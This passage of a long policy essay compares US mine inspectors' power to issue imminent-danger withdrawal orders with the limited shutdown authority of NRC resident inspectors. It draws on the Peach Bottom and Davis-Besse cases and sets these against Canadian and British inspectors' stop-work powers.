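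### A single machine

An inspector can confine an imminent-danger order to one machine. A federal appeals court in Washington therefore exaggerated in 2015 when it described section 107(a) as an "emergency blunderbuss" that simply closes the mine, in contrast to the orders that inspectors can tailor after an accident. Young and Althen quoted this description in their dissent.

In May 2013, MSHA inspector Bryan Chaix was at Knife River Construction's Vernalis Plant, a sand and gravel mine in California. He asked the driver of a scraper, a large earthmoving vehicle, to show that it could stop on a slope. Carrying about 70,000 pounds of material, the scraper crept down a 12 to 14 percent grade and did not stop until it reached level ground. It then set off toward the waste dump. Chaix told the company's foreman and safety manager that the scraper had to stop immediately and be taken out of service,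 but the rest of the mine could keep operating.

The two men didn't have their radios with them, so the driver never heard about the order. He returned a few minutes later and parked, and a mechanic fixed the brakes on site.

The commission upheld the order by three votes to two. Jordan and colleagues found that Chaix had reasonably feared the scraper would go over an embankment under construction at the dump. He believed the other ways to stop it could injure the driver. Young and Althen dissented again. The scraper had been going about two miles an hour between high walls, and the driver testified that he could have stopped it at any moment by lowering its cutting tool. They asked why Chaix, if he really thought the man might die, didn't send someone running for the radios in a truck a few yards away.

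Knife River is the weaker of the two divided decisions. The judge who first heard the case upheld the order but refused to classify the faulty brakes as a "significant and substantial" violation, although the commission had said in 1981 that such a violation can be less serious than an imminent danger. The majority explained that the judge had been answering different questions. He reviewed the order by asking whether Chaix's belief was reasonable when Chaix acted, but he decided on the violation by weighing all the evidence himself, including the driver's testimony that he had been in control throughout.

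Orders can also be far broader. ISHN's *MSHA announces results of August impact inspections* reported that MSHA based an order against the mine operator JJ&E on the company's practices as a whole, including poor examinations of the mine, weak oversight and recurring hazards. Production resumed after the company corrected the conditions and drew up a compliance plan. Poor oversight makes an accident more likely, but an inspector would find it hard to show that it could kill someone "at any moment", the test the commission set in *Utah Power & Light*. MSHA would therefore have to justify such an order mainly by the recurring hazards.

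### Challenging an order

A challenge goes first to one of the commission's judges, who asks whether the inspector abused her discretion. The Secretary must prove, on the balance of the evidence, that the inspector reasonably concluded there was an imminent danger. The judge considers what she knew and what she could reasonably have found out. Her sincere belief is not enough, and she must have investigated as much as the circumstances allowed. Her investigation might take seconds if a machine is about to cut coal in explosive gas, but she has more time to look around in an empty crosscut.

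This test gives inspectors more leeway than the test for orders after an accident, which came from M-Class Mining's challenge. In that case, the majority required an actual accident, however reasonable the inspector's mistake. An order under section 107(a) can stand even if the inspector was wrong about the danger, provided her belief was reasonable. It will not stand if she misunderstood what "imminent" means, even if she acted in good faith.

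Miners' representatives have the same 30 days as the operator to challenge an order. They can also challenge a decision to modify or end an order and ask the commission to reinstate it, so miners can object if they think MSHA has let people back in too soon.

The commission must offer a hearing "forthwith" and speed up the proceedings. At Cottonwood the judge held one a week after the order. Because neither the commission nor a court can suspend an imminent-danger order while a case is pending, the scoops stayed out of service until the company modified them and MSHA ended the order on September 7, 1990. The commission did not vacate the order until almost 14 months later. The commission took more than four and a half years to rule against Jim Walter Resources on the February 2011 order.

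Winning on review may therefore do little for an operator. It removes the order from the company's record and may help in a later case, but it does not recover the lost production.

Section 111 of the Mine Act requires the operator to pay miners idled by an imminent-danger order at their normal rate for the rest of the shift, whatever the result of any review. If the order is still in force when the next shift begins, the operator owes the miners idled on that shift up to four hours' pay. For example, if 20 miners earning $40 an hour have to leave two hours into an eight-hour shift, the operator owes them $4,800 for the remaining six hours. If the area is still closed to the next shift of 20 miners at the same rate, the operator owes that group up to $3,200.

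Miners can claim up to a week's lost pay if the order was issued because the operator failed to comply with a health or safety standard, but only once the order is final and everyone concerned has had a chance to be heard. If the imminent danger had natural causes and involved no violation, they would have only the shorter claim.

### How many orders, and how many mistakes?

No one appears to have published how many imminent-danger orders MSHA issues each year, how many of them operators contest, or how many MSHA or the commission later vacates.

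The most useful source is MSHA's *107(a) Orders Data Set*, which lists individual orders since January 2000 with their start and end dates. Anyone can count the entries for a given year, but the list leaves out orders that were later vacated, which are the ones needed to estimate how often inspectors stop work without good reason.

MSHA's *By the Numbers FY 1978-2025* gives yearly totals but does not list imminent-danger orders separately. In fiscal year 2025, MSHA issued 87,372 citations and orders that were still standing when it compiled the figures. It also recorded 1,777 "elevated enforcement actions", down from 6,037 in 2010, but did not define the term. If the category includes every imminent-danger order, MSHA issued at most 1,777 of them, and probably far fewer, since other kinds of withdrawal order would presumably count too. Inspectors issued only two imminent-danger orders at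 the 89 underground coal mines in the Appalachian Citizens' Law Center's table.

Figures on vacated orders are just as indirect. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *MSHA Can Improve How Violations Are Issued, Terminated, Modified, and Vacated* (2021) covered notices, safeguards, citations and orders together. Hendrix reports in the trade magazine Coal Age that the auditors examined 12,278 vacated violations out of about 736,000 violations, or roughly 1.7 percent. More than a fifth of those vacated had no reason or a vague one, such as "issued in error".

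That percentage is a poor guide to imminent-danger orders. Inspectors issue these orders under more pressure than ordinary citations, which could lead to more mistakes. But they issue them rarely, and a district manager must approve any decision to vacate one, which could shift the figure in the opposite direction.

Incomplete records add to the difficulty. Fennemore's *MSHA OIG Audit*, a law firm's account of the same audit, reported that more than 1,000 records of oral imminent-danger orders lacked key details, such as when inspectors gave the orders and to whom. An operator may need those details to challenge an order. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General (2026) found that MSHA was still vulnerable to problems known from earlier mine disasters, including the failure to issue withdrawal orders appropriately.

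The reasons for the orders are better documented. *Analysis of Fall-Related Imminent Danger Orders in the Metal/Nonmetal Mining Sector* (Hrica, Eiter and colleagues, 2020) covers orders issued from 2010 to 2017. Most concerned the risk of falling, often for workers on top of a vehicle, on plant equipment under repair or near a high rock face. In 84 percent of those cases, workers had no fall protection, were not using it or were using it wrongly. In most cases, a single basic precaution, such as wearing a harness, would have let them do the job safely.

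## The resident nuclear inspector: who can order a shutdown

The NRC created resident inspectors to get its staff into nuclear plants, but gave them no power to stop a reactor. In the mid-1970s its inspectors worked from regional offices and spent only about a quarter of their time at the plants, much of it reading records, according to an early review in the NRC's files. In June 1977 the commissioners decided to station an inspector at every operating plant, and the first 20 moved to their plants the following summer. The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 sped up the programme. By 1981 every operating site had resident inspectors, according to *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*, a short history by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group.

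### The case against an inspector in the control room

After Three Mile Island, President Carter wanted a greater federal presence at nuclear plants. His budget office asked the NRC how it could monitor vital operations full-time and what it would take to keep a federal official in every control room. The NRC's chairman replied in a letter that a full-time control-room inspector was not viable (NRC, 1980).

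Most of the chairman's reasons were practical. The job would need many people, each trained to roughly the level of a senior reactor operator, and they would have so little to do that the NRC might struggle to keep them. An inspector confined to the control room also could not check whether a pump worked or a repair crew had done its job.

His other reason was that when a reactor needed prompt action, operators might "consult with or defer to" the inspector on decisions "that must be made by responsible licensee management". The letter gave no example of an operator doing this, but the worry is reasonable. An operator with a few minutes to decide whether to shut down might well look to the inspector beside them, and may take the inspector's silence as approval.

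The same worry applies more strongly to an inspector who can order a shutdown, because his silence would mean he had decided not to order one, and less to an inspector who visits the control room for an hour and then leaves to look at a pump. The NRC chose short visits, and supplemented them with dedicated telephone lines between control rooms and headquarters and a plan to transmit plant data electronically.

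The chairman also listed alternatives, including one borrowed from aviation, in which a plant employee could act as the control-room inspector. The NRC would certify him and he would answer to it, and the company could not dismiss him for what he did in that role. The chairman doubted that this would reassure the public.

### What a resident can do

A federal rule, 10 CFR 50.70, requires the company to give a resident inspector the same immediate access to the plant as a regular employee, as long as the inspector follows the security and radiation-safety rules. Employees may not warn each other that he is coming. He can walk into the control room at 3 a.m., read the logbook and ask why an alarm is lit. If the answer worries him, he can call his superiors or the NRC's operations centre, which is open all night.

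The resident inspector also writes up what he finds, but someone else approves the report. When two residents inspected the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, their branch chief, the regional manager directly above them, approved the report (NRC, 2001).

The resident cannot order the operators to do anything. The chairman's 1980 letter assigned such decisions to the company's management, and the NRC's current manual does not change that. The NRC's *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026) lists the responsibilities and authorities of officials from the head of the reactor office down to the regional administrator, but does not list any for residents.

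### How an urgent finding travels

Suppose a resident inspector at Davis-Besse concludes in October 2026 that neither of two backup cooling pumps would start in an emergency. He first tells the shift supervisor and the plant's managers. At this stage he can only try to persuade them, but that may be enough. If the managers agree that the pumps have failed, the reactor's licence may require them to shut down even without an order.

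If they disagree, he calls his branch chief. Davis-Besse belongs to a branch of the NRC's Region III that also covers the Perry, Fermi and Dresden plants. The branch chief can question the company himself, get specialists to look at the pumps, or take the matter to the regional administrator, who runs the region and can move inspectors to a plant in trouble.

The regional administrator can send a *confirmatory action letter*, which records steps the company has agreed to take, such as keeping a reactor shut until the NRC is satisfied with the repair. The letter is quick to issue, and companies seldom want to be seen breaking such a promise. But the NRC can't use one without the company's agreement, and if the company breaks its promise, the NRC needs an order to compel it.

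An NRC order can modify, suspend or revoke a licence, according to the NRC's *Enforcement Manual* (2024). Under 10 CFR 2.202, the NRC can make an order effective immediately if it finds that public health, safety or interest requires this, or that the company broke the rules wilfully. The company must then obey without waiting for a hearing. Regional offices start most enforcement cases, but orders normally come from headquarters.

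The five commissioners who head the NRC have given senior staff the power to sign orders. Under the enforcement policy in force around 2001, a deputy executive director or the director of the Office of Enforcement normally issued enforcement orders. The executive director for operations, the agency's top staff official, could issue the more significant ones. The director of the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation, which licenses reactors, could also issue orders. The eCFR's *Statement of Organization and General Information* gives the chairman ultimate authority over everything the NRC does in an emergency at a plant.

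In 2026 the NRC added a level to this chain, the Office of the Chief Nuclear Reactor Inspector. All four regional administrators report to its director. According to the NRC, routine decisions about reactors stay in the regions and higher-level ones go to the director, so a proposal to shut down a plant would presumably reach the director. The office also includes the staff who handle enforcement policy and investigations.

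The NRC announced in *Changes Ahead* that it aimed to complete the change by mid-summer. But in early June the regulation on the agency's organisation still placed the regions and the old Office of Enforcement directly under the executive director, so it did not settle who would take over the enforcement director's power to sign orders.

These steps need not take long, since a resident, a branch chief and a regional administrator could all be on one telephone call. But by 2004 the NRC had ordered only one operating power plant to shut down in its 28-year history, according to *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

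One order in 28 years could mean that plants were well run, or that companies shut them down before the NRC had to. It could also mean that the NRC was reluctant to act. The GAO had found evidence of reluctance in 1997, in a report excerpted in EFMR's *Cumulative Effects of Regulation*, a compilation by a critic of the agency. The GAO studied three sites, Millstone, Salem and Cooper, where serious problems had gone uncorrected for years. In each case the NRC forced the company to fix the problems only after the company had shut the reactors down itself.

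A former senior resident inspector at Millstone told the auditors that he had watched performance slip for several years and that the NRC should have been tougher. Other inspectors told them that the guidance on when to shut down a plant did not cover every situation. Maintenance backlogs like Millstone's would rarely count as an imminent danger in a mine, so a mine inspector's power to halt work on the spot might not have helped him. But a mine inspector could also have used the slower withdrawal orders for violations that an operator fails to fix.

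### Peach Bottom, 1987

The one shutdown order came after the NRC's regional office for the north-east received a report on March 24, 1987, that control-room staff at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania had been sleeping on duty. The plant had two working reactors, and Unit 2 was already shut for refuelling.

Starting the next day, before any shutdown order, the region kept inspectors in the control room almost continuously, with two on each evening and night shift so that they could relieve each other. Investigators checked the allegation during this time. On March 31, a week after the tip, the NRC ordered the company, Philadelphia Electric, to shut down Unit 3 within 36 hours.

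The NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987), which the agency sent to other plants, reports that for at least five months one or more of the control-room staff had at times slept or been inattentive, particularly between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m. It also reports that shift managers and more senior plant managers either knew and condoned it or should have known. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million*, an NRC official testified that three of the four operators on a shift had once been dozing at the same time as their superintendent.

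Victor Stello, the NRC's executive director for operations, wrote the shutdown order, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers*. Stello (1988), in *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*, told the commissioners that the agency had acted once its investigators had validated the information. The NRC explained in its *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) that it shut the plant because it no longer had reasonable assurance that the company would run it safely. This reason did not depend on an equipment failure.

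It is less clear whether the plant's own resident inspectors knew. They had an office on the site, but the notice to other plants traces the case to the tip and mentions no earlier warning from them. They may not have been there at the right time, since a resident who works 40 hours a week is present for less than a quarter of the week, and the worst of the sleeping was at night. If they did not know, the power to stop the reactor would not have helped them.

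Once the NRC knew, it took a week to escalate, which is a long time for what it called an immediate threat to public health and safety. The company then had another 36 hours. But the NRC inspectors in the control room made the delay much less dangerous, because they could at least see whether the operators were awake.

The watch also briefly tested the idea that the NRC had rejected in 1980. Before dawn on March 30, an inspector borrowed from another plant grew so drowsy that he left the control room to revive himself, and an operator reportedly claimed to have woken him twice. A technician complained that inspectors were distracting operators by chatting with them. NRC investigators did not substantiate either allegation. Still, the inspector's drowsiness lends some support to the chairman's point that a control-room inspector would have too little to do.

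The order stayed in force for about two years. Philadelphia Electric replaced managers from the shift level up to the chief executive, hiring about half of the new ones from outside the company. The NRC, which had never fined individual operators before, proposed fines of $1.25 million for the company and $500 to $1,000 each for 33 current or former operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Operators Slept on Job; Fine of $1.25 Million Proposed*. The commissioners themselves lifted the order, by three votes to none, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. By contrast, a mine inspector can end an imminent-danger order on the day she issues it.

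### Davis-Besse: the signs

At Davis-Besse the resident inspectors saw signs of the hazard for years without recognising it. The reactor sits in a steel vessel full of hot, pressurised water. The vessel's bolted lid, called the head, is about six inches thick, and in 2001 it had 69 vertical tubes, called nozzles, passing through it. The water contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. If a nozzle cracks, the water can leak out, and under some conditions its acid eats through carbon steel.

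The licence allowed up to one gallon a minute of leakage from unidentified sources, but none from the vessel and the other parts that hold the pressure. If the company, FirstEnergy, found any leakage from those parts, it had to shut down the reactor within 36 hours. Until mid-1998 the unidentified leakage was at most about 0.06 gallons a minute. It then rose to as much as 0.8, largely because of a faulty valve. FirstEnergy repaired the valve in 1999, but leakage settled at 0.15 to 0.25 gallons a minute, several times the old rate.

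Another sign was the boric acid that coated the air coolers in the reactor building. Workers had seldom needed to clean the coolers before, but they cleaned them 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001. Acid also clogged the filters on the radiation monitors hundreds of times, and the filters collected rust.

The GAO found that the residents knew about all these signs of leakage. A FirstEnergy official also recalled showing one of them a report with photographs of rust-coloured acid on the vessel head during the refuelling shutdown in 2000. The resident did not remember the report, but told the auditors he would not have thought it significant at the time. His colleague did not remember it either, and said he would have relied on the company's plan to clean the head before restarting.

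The resident told regional officials about some of the conditions at the plant, but the region sent no extra inspectors. It was short of staff, was busy with plants that looked worse, and considered FirstEnergy a good performer. A regional branch chief who supervised inspection of the vessel head in 2000 said he had not known about the acid on the coolers and filters. The information never reached a specialist who might have worked out what it meant.

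On-the-spot authority would not have changed this, because nobody at the plant saw a reason to halt operations. Escalation did little better, because it depends on inspectors at the site recognising that a finding is worth reporting to their superiors, and the residents thought they were looking at a minor maintenance problem.

### Davis-Besse: the order that the NRC did not issue

In spring 2001, inspections at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found large cracks running around several nozzles, which could cause a nozzle to snap off. In August the NRC sent similar plants a bulletin asking them either to inspect their nozzles by December 31, which required a shutdown, or to explain why they were safe without an inspection.

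The NRC can use a bulletin to require a reply, but not a shutdown. Brian Sheron, a senior NRC official, insisted on this in Ideastream's *Regulating the NRC* (2002), a public radio report, after critics treated the December date as binding. FirstEnergy proposed to wait for its next refuelling shutdown, which would begin on March 31, 2002.

Headquarters staff were exchanging drafts of an order by October 30, NRC records show. They had found that the reactor did not meet four of five safety principles, according to NIRS, a group that campaigns against nuclear power. The official who planned to issue the order wrote in an internal NRC memo that FirstEnergy had not provided enough information to justify a delay.

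William Travers, then the executive director for operations, sent the order to the commissioners for information in *Issuance of Order Regarding Response to Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) Bulletin 2001-01*. He told them that the staff would issue it no sooner than five working days later. The order would take effect as soon as it was issued and would require the reactor to stop producing power by December 31.

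The staff never issued the shutdown order. After more talks, the NRC and FirstEnergy compromised on a shutdown in mid-February. The agency said the risk of an accident in the meantime was relatively low. The GAO did not find the process credible. It concluded that the NRC's risk estimate was flawed and too low, and that even this estimate was above the level the agency generally accepted. The NRC also took more than a year to set out its reasons.

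The NRC's inspector general concluded that staff had allowed the delay largely because they worried about what a shutdown would cost FirstEnergy. ENR, a construction trade magazine, reported that the NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, sharply criticised that finding. Either way, the company and NRC headquarters negotiated the decision. The resident inspectors' chance to raise the alarm had come in earlier years.

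The reactor shut down on February 16, 2002. In March, FirstEnergy found three cracked nozzles, roughly as NRC staff had predicted. It also found a pineapple-sized cavity in the vessel head, which nobody had predicted. Acid had eaten through the carbon steel down to a stainless-steel lining less than a third of an inch thick, which was bulging and showed signs of cracking. If the lining had burst, cooling water would have poured out of the reactor. The core would probably have melted if the backup systems had then failed too.

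The NRC later estimated, with many caveats, that the head could have lasted 2 to 13 months after February 16. At the lower end, shutting down on March 31, as FirstEnergy preferred, would have left only about two weeks to spare.

The order would have stopped the reactor 47 days sooner. That would have helped, but the corrosion had gone undetected for at least four years, so most of the danger had built up before anyone drafted an order. Headquarters then had both a finding and the authority to act on it, but accepted a later shutdown date. Moving that authority to the resident inspectors would not have fixed either failure.

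A clearer legal test might have helped with the second. A mine inspector who finds an imminent danger must issue an order, and the Mine Act defines the term in a sentence. NRC staff had no guidance for shutdown decisions, so they used guidance on whether to approve licence changes. The GAO recommended that the NRC write guidance for shutdowns, but the NRC refused, saying its existing guidance was sufficient.

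After the cavity was found, the NRC used a confirmatory action letter to make restarting the plant depend on the agency's approval. By then FirstEnergy had little reason to refuse. The plant stayed shut until March 2004, and the shutdown and repairs cost the company about $640 million.

### What the new office changes

The 2026 reorganisation does not change the resident inspectors' legal powers. It could speed up escalation, because the director above the regional administrators now also has enforcement staff and investigators in the same office. A case like Peach Bottom, which needed all of them within a week, would involve fewer separate chiefs.

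Davis-Besse is a harder case for the new structure because the staff who drafted the shutdown order worked in the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation, which remains separate and keeps responsibility for licensing. The new director is supposed to coordinate closely with that office, but a dispute over cracked nozzles might still involve two offices, one concerned mainly with inspection and the other with licensing.

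Disagreement within the agency may also become more awkward. The NRC's programme for staff who think a decision is wrong has moved from the Office of Enforcement to the new office. A resident who believes that his regional administrator has dismissed a serious hazard would therefore be using a programme run by the office they both work for. Concentrating decisions this way makes them more consistent, as the NRC intends, but gives one director more power to let a matter drop.

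Camacho (2026), in *NRC weighs slashing inspections as part of a wider agency shake-up*, reported that the new structure and the cut in inspection hours were part of the same reorganisation, pushed by the Trump administration, that also strengthened the licensing of new reactors. The commissioners have asked for a plan to train regional inspection staff for licensing work, according to *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis.

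They also changed the criteria for what inspectors write down, so that reports will contain fewer findings of very low safety significance. This saves time, and most such findings are trivial. But the NRC made a similar change in 2000, when it limited inspection reports to issues of more than minor significance. Inspectors had previously mentioned the leakage, acid and rust at Davis-Besse in their reports, but after the change they left them out because the leak was below the legal limit. A resident can still raise such things by telephone, but a corrosion specialist who is not on the call won't see them in a report.

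## Does the hazard explain why mines and reactors differ?

The best justification for letting mine inspectors, but not resident inspectors at reactors, halt operations on the spot is that the hazards differ. If that is right, the United States was sensible to treat them differently, and Canada and Britain took a risk by giving their nuclear inspectors something close to that authority.

### The argument, premise by premise

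The hazards may explain the difference because they affect how much one inspector can find out alone. In a mine, an inspector can often see the hazard or measure it, as when a detector shows 5 percent methane. At a reactor, the question is often whether idle equipment would work in an emergency. To know whether a backup pump would start and keep running, someone may have to compare test records, wiring diagrams and the plant's safety analysis. GAO auditors found that the NRC relies on its staff's professional judgement and divides the work among resident inspectors, regional offices and headquarters. A resident inspector acting alone might therefore have only part of the evidence.

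Withdrawing miners from a gassy section also makes an explosion there much less likely to hurt them, even if nobody has fixed the ventilation. A reactor also endangers its neighbours, and an inspector cannot move them by stopping the plant. Shutting down the reactor reduces the danger but does not end it, because the fuel keeps producing heat.

A mistaken halt is usually less disruptive in a mine, too. Most withdrawal orders idle one area or one machine while the rest of the mine keeps working. A large reactor supplies about 1,000 megawatts of electricity, and a shutdown takes all of it off the grid.

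On these premises, an inspector acting alone at a reactor would be wrong more often than one at a mine, would remove less of the danger, and would do more damage when he was wrong. The power would still be worth having if nothing else could stop the reactor in time, so the argument also depends on the premise that something else can.

### What stops a reactor

A reactor's fastest protection is automatic, and no inspector could act as quickly. Several independent sets of sensors measure quantities such as pressure, coolant flow and the rate of the nuclear reaction. When the readings from enough sets pass a preset limit (two out of four in many designs), the system shuts down the reactor. In a pressurised-water reactor, it cuts the power to the devices that hold up the control rods, and the rods drop into the core within a few seconds.

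Control room operators can also trip the reactor by hand without first asking an executive or an inspector. The NRC licenses these operators individually.

The technical specifications deal with slower problems. According to the NRC, they cover safety limits, automatic protection settings, operating conditions, the tests that check these, design features and administrative controls. The operating conditions normally require every redundant part of a safety system to work, so that one failure cannot disable the system. The NRC explained in a 1980 letter that when a plant loses this redundancy, its operator must put it in a safe condition within a specified time. A typical limit for one failed set of emergency cooling equipment is 72 hours.

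If the plant cannot meet a condition and the specifications give no other instruction, a default rule called LCO 3.0.3 applies (LCO stands for "limiting condition for operation"). Suppose the operators of a pressurised-water reactor discover at noon on Monday that neither backup cooling pump works, and the default rule applies. They have these deadlines:

| Deadline | Hours since discovery | What the operators must have done |
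|---|---|---|
| 1 p.m. Monday | 1 | Begun the steps toward shutdown |
| 7 p.m. Monday | 7 | Reached hot standby, with the nuclear reaction stopped but the cooling water still very hot |
| 1 a.m. Tuesday | 13 | Reached hot shutdown, with the water below about 350°F |
| 1 a.m. Wednesday | 37 | Reached cold shutdown, with the water at or below about 200°F |

The NRC's explanation of the rule confirms the total of 37 hours for a reactor that starts at power. *TS 3/4.0 Applicability*, a set of study notes, divides this into one hour to begin, then six, six and 24 more. TSTF, an industry task force on technical specifications, also gives deadlines of 7, 13 and 37 hours for boiling-water reactors, though the reactor need only reach startup mode by the first. Operators can stop the shutdown if they repair enough equipment to meet the condition again.

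The NRC can also let a plant run past a deadline. The company can ask for a notice of enforcement discretion if a shutdown would bring no safety benefit, or if severe weather means the region badly needs the electricity. If the agency grants one, it does not enforce the limit for a short, stated period. In a case like the two pumps, the licence already requires a shutdown, so the NRC's practical choice may be whether to allow a delay.

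These protections work only if somebody foresaw the problem and a person or instrument detects it. At Davis-Besse nobody recognised the leak, so the licence's 36-hour clock never started. At Peach Bottom no sensor tripped the reactor when its operators fell asleep, although anyone who walked into the control room at the right moment could have seen this without doing a calculation.

### Is a stopped reactor safer?

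When the nuclear reaction stops, radioactive material in the fuel still gives off roughly 6 or 7 percent of the reactor's full heat output. This decay heat falls to about 1.5 percent after an hour and 0.4 percent after a day. For a reactor that normally produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, that is about 200 megawatts at first, 45 after an hour and 12 after a day. The plant must remove that heat, and since it no longer generates electricity, its pumps depend on the grid or on backup power. At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011, three reactors shut down automatically after an earthquake, but their cores melted after a tsunami knocked out the power for cooling.

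Cooling a reactor down can also put stress on its parts. In Canadian reactors the fuel sits in pressure tubes, which absorb hydrogen as they age. According to the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's *Record of Decision DEC 21-H11* (2021), these tubes resist cracking best at full-power temperatures, whatever their hydrogen content. While the reactor heats up or cools down, they crack more easily, and their hydrogen content affects how easily.

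US regulators have tried to avoid needless shutdowns for related reasons. An NRC notice in the Federal Register (2006) dealt with changes to the conditions that force a hurried shutdown at plants of one design. Another NRC notice in the Federal Register (2007) proposed changing the shutdown state that some plants must reach for short repairs, provided the company assesses and manages the risk.

All this is a good reason to take care over when and how to stop a reactor, but it is much less relevant to who should be able to order the shutdown. An inspector could order the operators to begin the same controlled shutdown they would carry out under LCO 3.0.3 and let them set the pace. The automatic system can also trip the reactor at any moment, so a plant that could not handle an unplanned stop would be unsafe to run.

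The effect on the grid is a weak premise for the same reason. Grid operators already keep reserves in case a large unit fails without warning. They can handle a shutdown over several hours more easily than a sudden trip, although it may still be expensive and, in a heatwave, risky.

### What a Canadian inspector may order

Canadian nuclear inspectors can halt operations on the spot, a power that US resident inspectors lack. Under section 35(1) of Canada's *Nuclear Safety and Control Act* (1997), an inspector may order a licensee to take any measure the inspector considers necessary to protect health, safety or the environment, or to maintain national security or compliance with international obligations. The inspector does not have to find an imminent danger. Under section 35(2), an inspector may in some circumstances order people, with or without a licence, to put a nuclear facility in a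 state that creates no unreasonable risk. Neither subsection exempts a running reactor.

According to the CNSC's *Making, Reviewing and Receiving Orders under the Nuclear Safety and Control Act* (2003), an inspector could order someone by word of mouth to stop work immediately, and follow up in writing. Recipients must obey at once, unless the order gives them longer, even if they have had no chance to argue. Inspectors were supposed to rule out gentler methods first. They also had to tell the recipient that an order was coming, partly so that the recipient could check whether it was safe to comply. This warning is a sensible precaution at a reactor, where a badly handled stop can do harm, and it might take only a short conversation.

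Every order then goes to review, even if the recipient doesn't object. Under the CNSC's *REGDOC-3.5.2, Compliance and Enforcement, Volume II*, which replaced the 2003 guide, the inspector must refer the order within 10 days to the Commission, the tribunal that heads the CNSC, or to a designated officer whom the Commission has authorised to review it. The reviewer offers the recipient a hearing and then confirms, amends, revokes or replaces the order. A US mine operator, by contrast, gets a review only on request.

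In recent orders, inspectors have stopped work quickly and often narrowly. The CNSC's *Order issued to Worley Canada Services Ltd* (2025) came during an unannounced inspection. It barred the company, which used portable nuclear gauges, from all licensed activity until it had a radiation safety officer with proper training and enough support. The CNSC closed the order two months later. In another case, the CNSC (2025) told a licensee to stop using its radiation devices and lock its gauges away.

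On July 9, 2026, inspectors confirmed that a laser at a Quebec research institute was accelerating particles without the necessary licence. The CNSC's *Order issued to Institut national de la recherche scientifique* (2026) stopped that use the same day. Elsewhere in Quebec, the CNSC limited everyone to five hours a week in certain Groupe ABS offices because of radiation. People can therefore escape some nuclear hazards by leaving the area, as miners do.

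Uranium mines are the closest comparison with MSHA. At the Rabbit Lake mine and mill in Saskatchewan, inspectors checked the emergency team's coats and helmets in October 2023 and found that most of those they examined had expired. The company had known for at least a year. The next day, inspector Richard Snider signed the CNSC's *Order by an inspector under subsection 35(1)* (2023) at the site, which suspended non-essential welding and other work that could start a fire but did not close the mill. At another uranium mine, the CNSC's *Order issued to Cameco Corporation, Cigar Lake* (2022) prohibited only dumping new material on one waste pile.

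The CNSC handled a problem at power reactors differently. In July 2021 Bruce Power reported that pressure tubes in two of its Ontario reactors contained more hydrogen than the limit of 120 parts per million. This hazard fits the argument well, because an inspector can't see hydrogen in the wall of a tube. The company's models had failed to predict the high readings, which cast doubt on other reactors too.

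Three weeks after the first report, Ramzi Jammal, the CNSC's chief regulatory operations officer, signed the *Order by a Designated Officer under Paragraph 37(2)(f) and Subsection 35(1)* (2021) in Ottawa. The order did not affect running reactors, but it required Bruce Power to get the Commission's approval before restarting any of five reactors that cooled down during a shutdown. Jammal issued similar orders for two Ontario Power Generation plants the next day. The regulator said it was acting out of an "abundance of caution", according to World Nuclear News' *Canadian regulator issues order on plant restarts* (2021).

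The Commission held a hearing on September 10. It confirmed two of the three orders and removed two reactors at the Pickering plant from the third, because their tubes were younger and it was confident they would stay within the limit. Neither company had contested the orders.

Canadian law therefore gives an inspector much the same power over a reactor as over a portable gauge, but officials used it differently. Inspectors acted within a day on expired helmets and an unlicensed laser, while a senior official acted on the reactors after weeks of analysis. He could have ordered a shutdown but chose a ban on restarting instead. These cases support the hazard explanation, but they are few, and none involved an obvious danger in a reactor's control room.

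### British nuclear inspectors

British inspectors can stop an activity by serving a prohibition notice. Section 22 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, *Prohibition notices*, requires only that an inspector be "of the opinion" that the activity involves, or will involve, a risk of serious personal injury. The notice can take effect immediately or after a set time. Work cannot resume until the problem is fixed, and the recipient can appeal to an employment tribunal, according to Breckland Council's guide *Enforcing Health & Safety Law*.

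The same power covers ordinary workplaces and nuclear sites. In *Types of notice*, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's main workplace safety regulator, gives inspectors the examples of a defective scaffold and an unguarded power press. According to HSE's *Improvement and prohibition notices*, some inspectors must follow internal procedures before serving a notice, so a legal power to act alone does not always mean that an inspector will.

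The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has used these notices for hazards that would be familiar in a mine. ONR's *Prohibition Notice issued to AWE Aldermaston* (2022) closed part of a plutonium facility at a nuclear weapons site unless the operator had a safe system for working there, because the air might contain too little oxygen. ONR had sent an enforcement letter two months earlier, so this was not a snap decision. At the Hinkley Point C construction site, inspectors served three notices on the day they visited, five days after a death there. The notices covered only specific activities involving vehicles and machinery (ONR, 2022).

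For a less urgent problem, ONR served EDF Energy an improvement notice, which sets a deadline but does not stop work (ONR, 2026). EDF Energy had until March 20, 2026, to improve how it managed portable electrical equipment at the Hunterston B site.

None of these notices stopped a working power reactor. Hinkley Point C was still under construction, and Hunterston B had already stopped generating. A standard condition of British nuclear site licences separately requires the operator to shut down a plant or process when ONR directs it to. An inspector can therefore keep people out of a dangerous room without having to decide whether a reactor should run.

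On-the-spot authority works less well when nobody present can confirm the danger. *HSE wrong to issue a prohibition notice*, a note by the law firm Burges Salmon, describes three inspectors who found exposed electrical conductors at a transformer. The inspectors believed the conductors were dead, but the company had no proof and nobody authorised to test them was on site. They issued a prohibition notice, which turned out to be wrong. Work at height is easier to judge by looking. In *Mr B Singh v HSE*, which concerned such work, the Employment Tribunal upheld two prohibition notices, one with changes.

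### Mine hazards that need a laboratory

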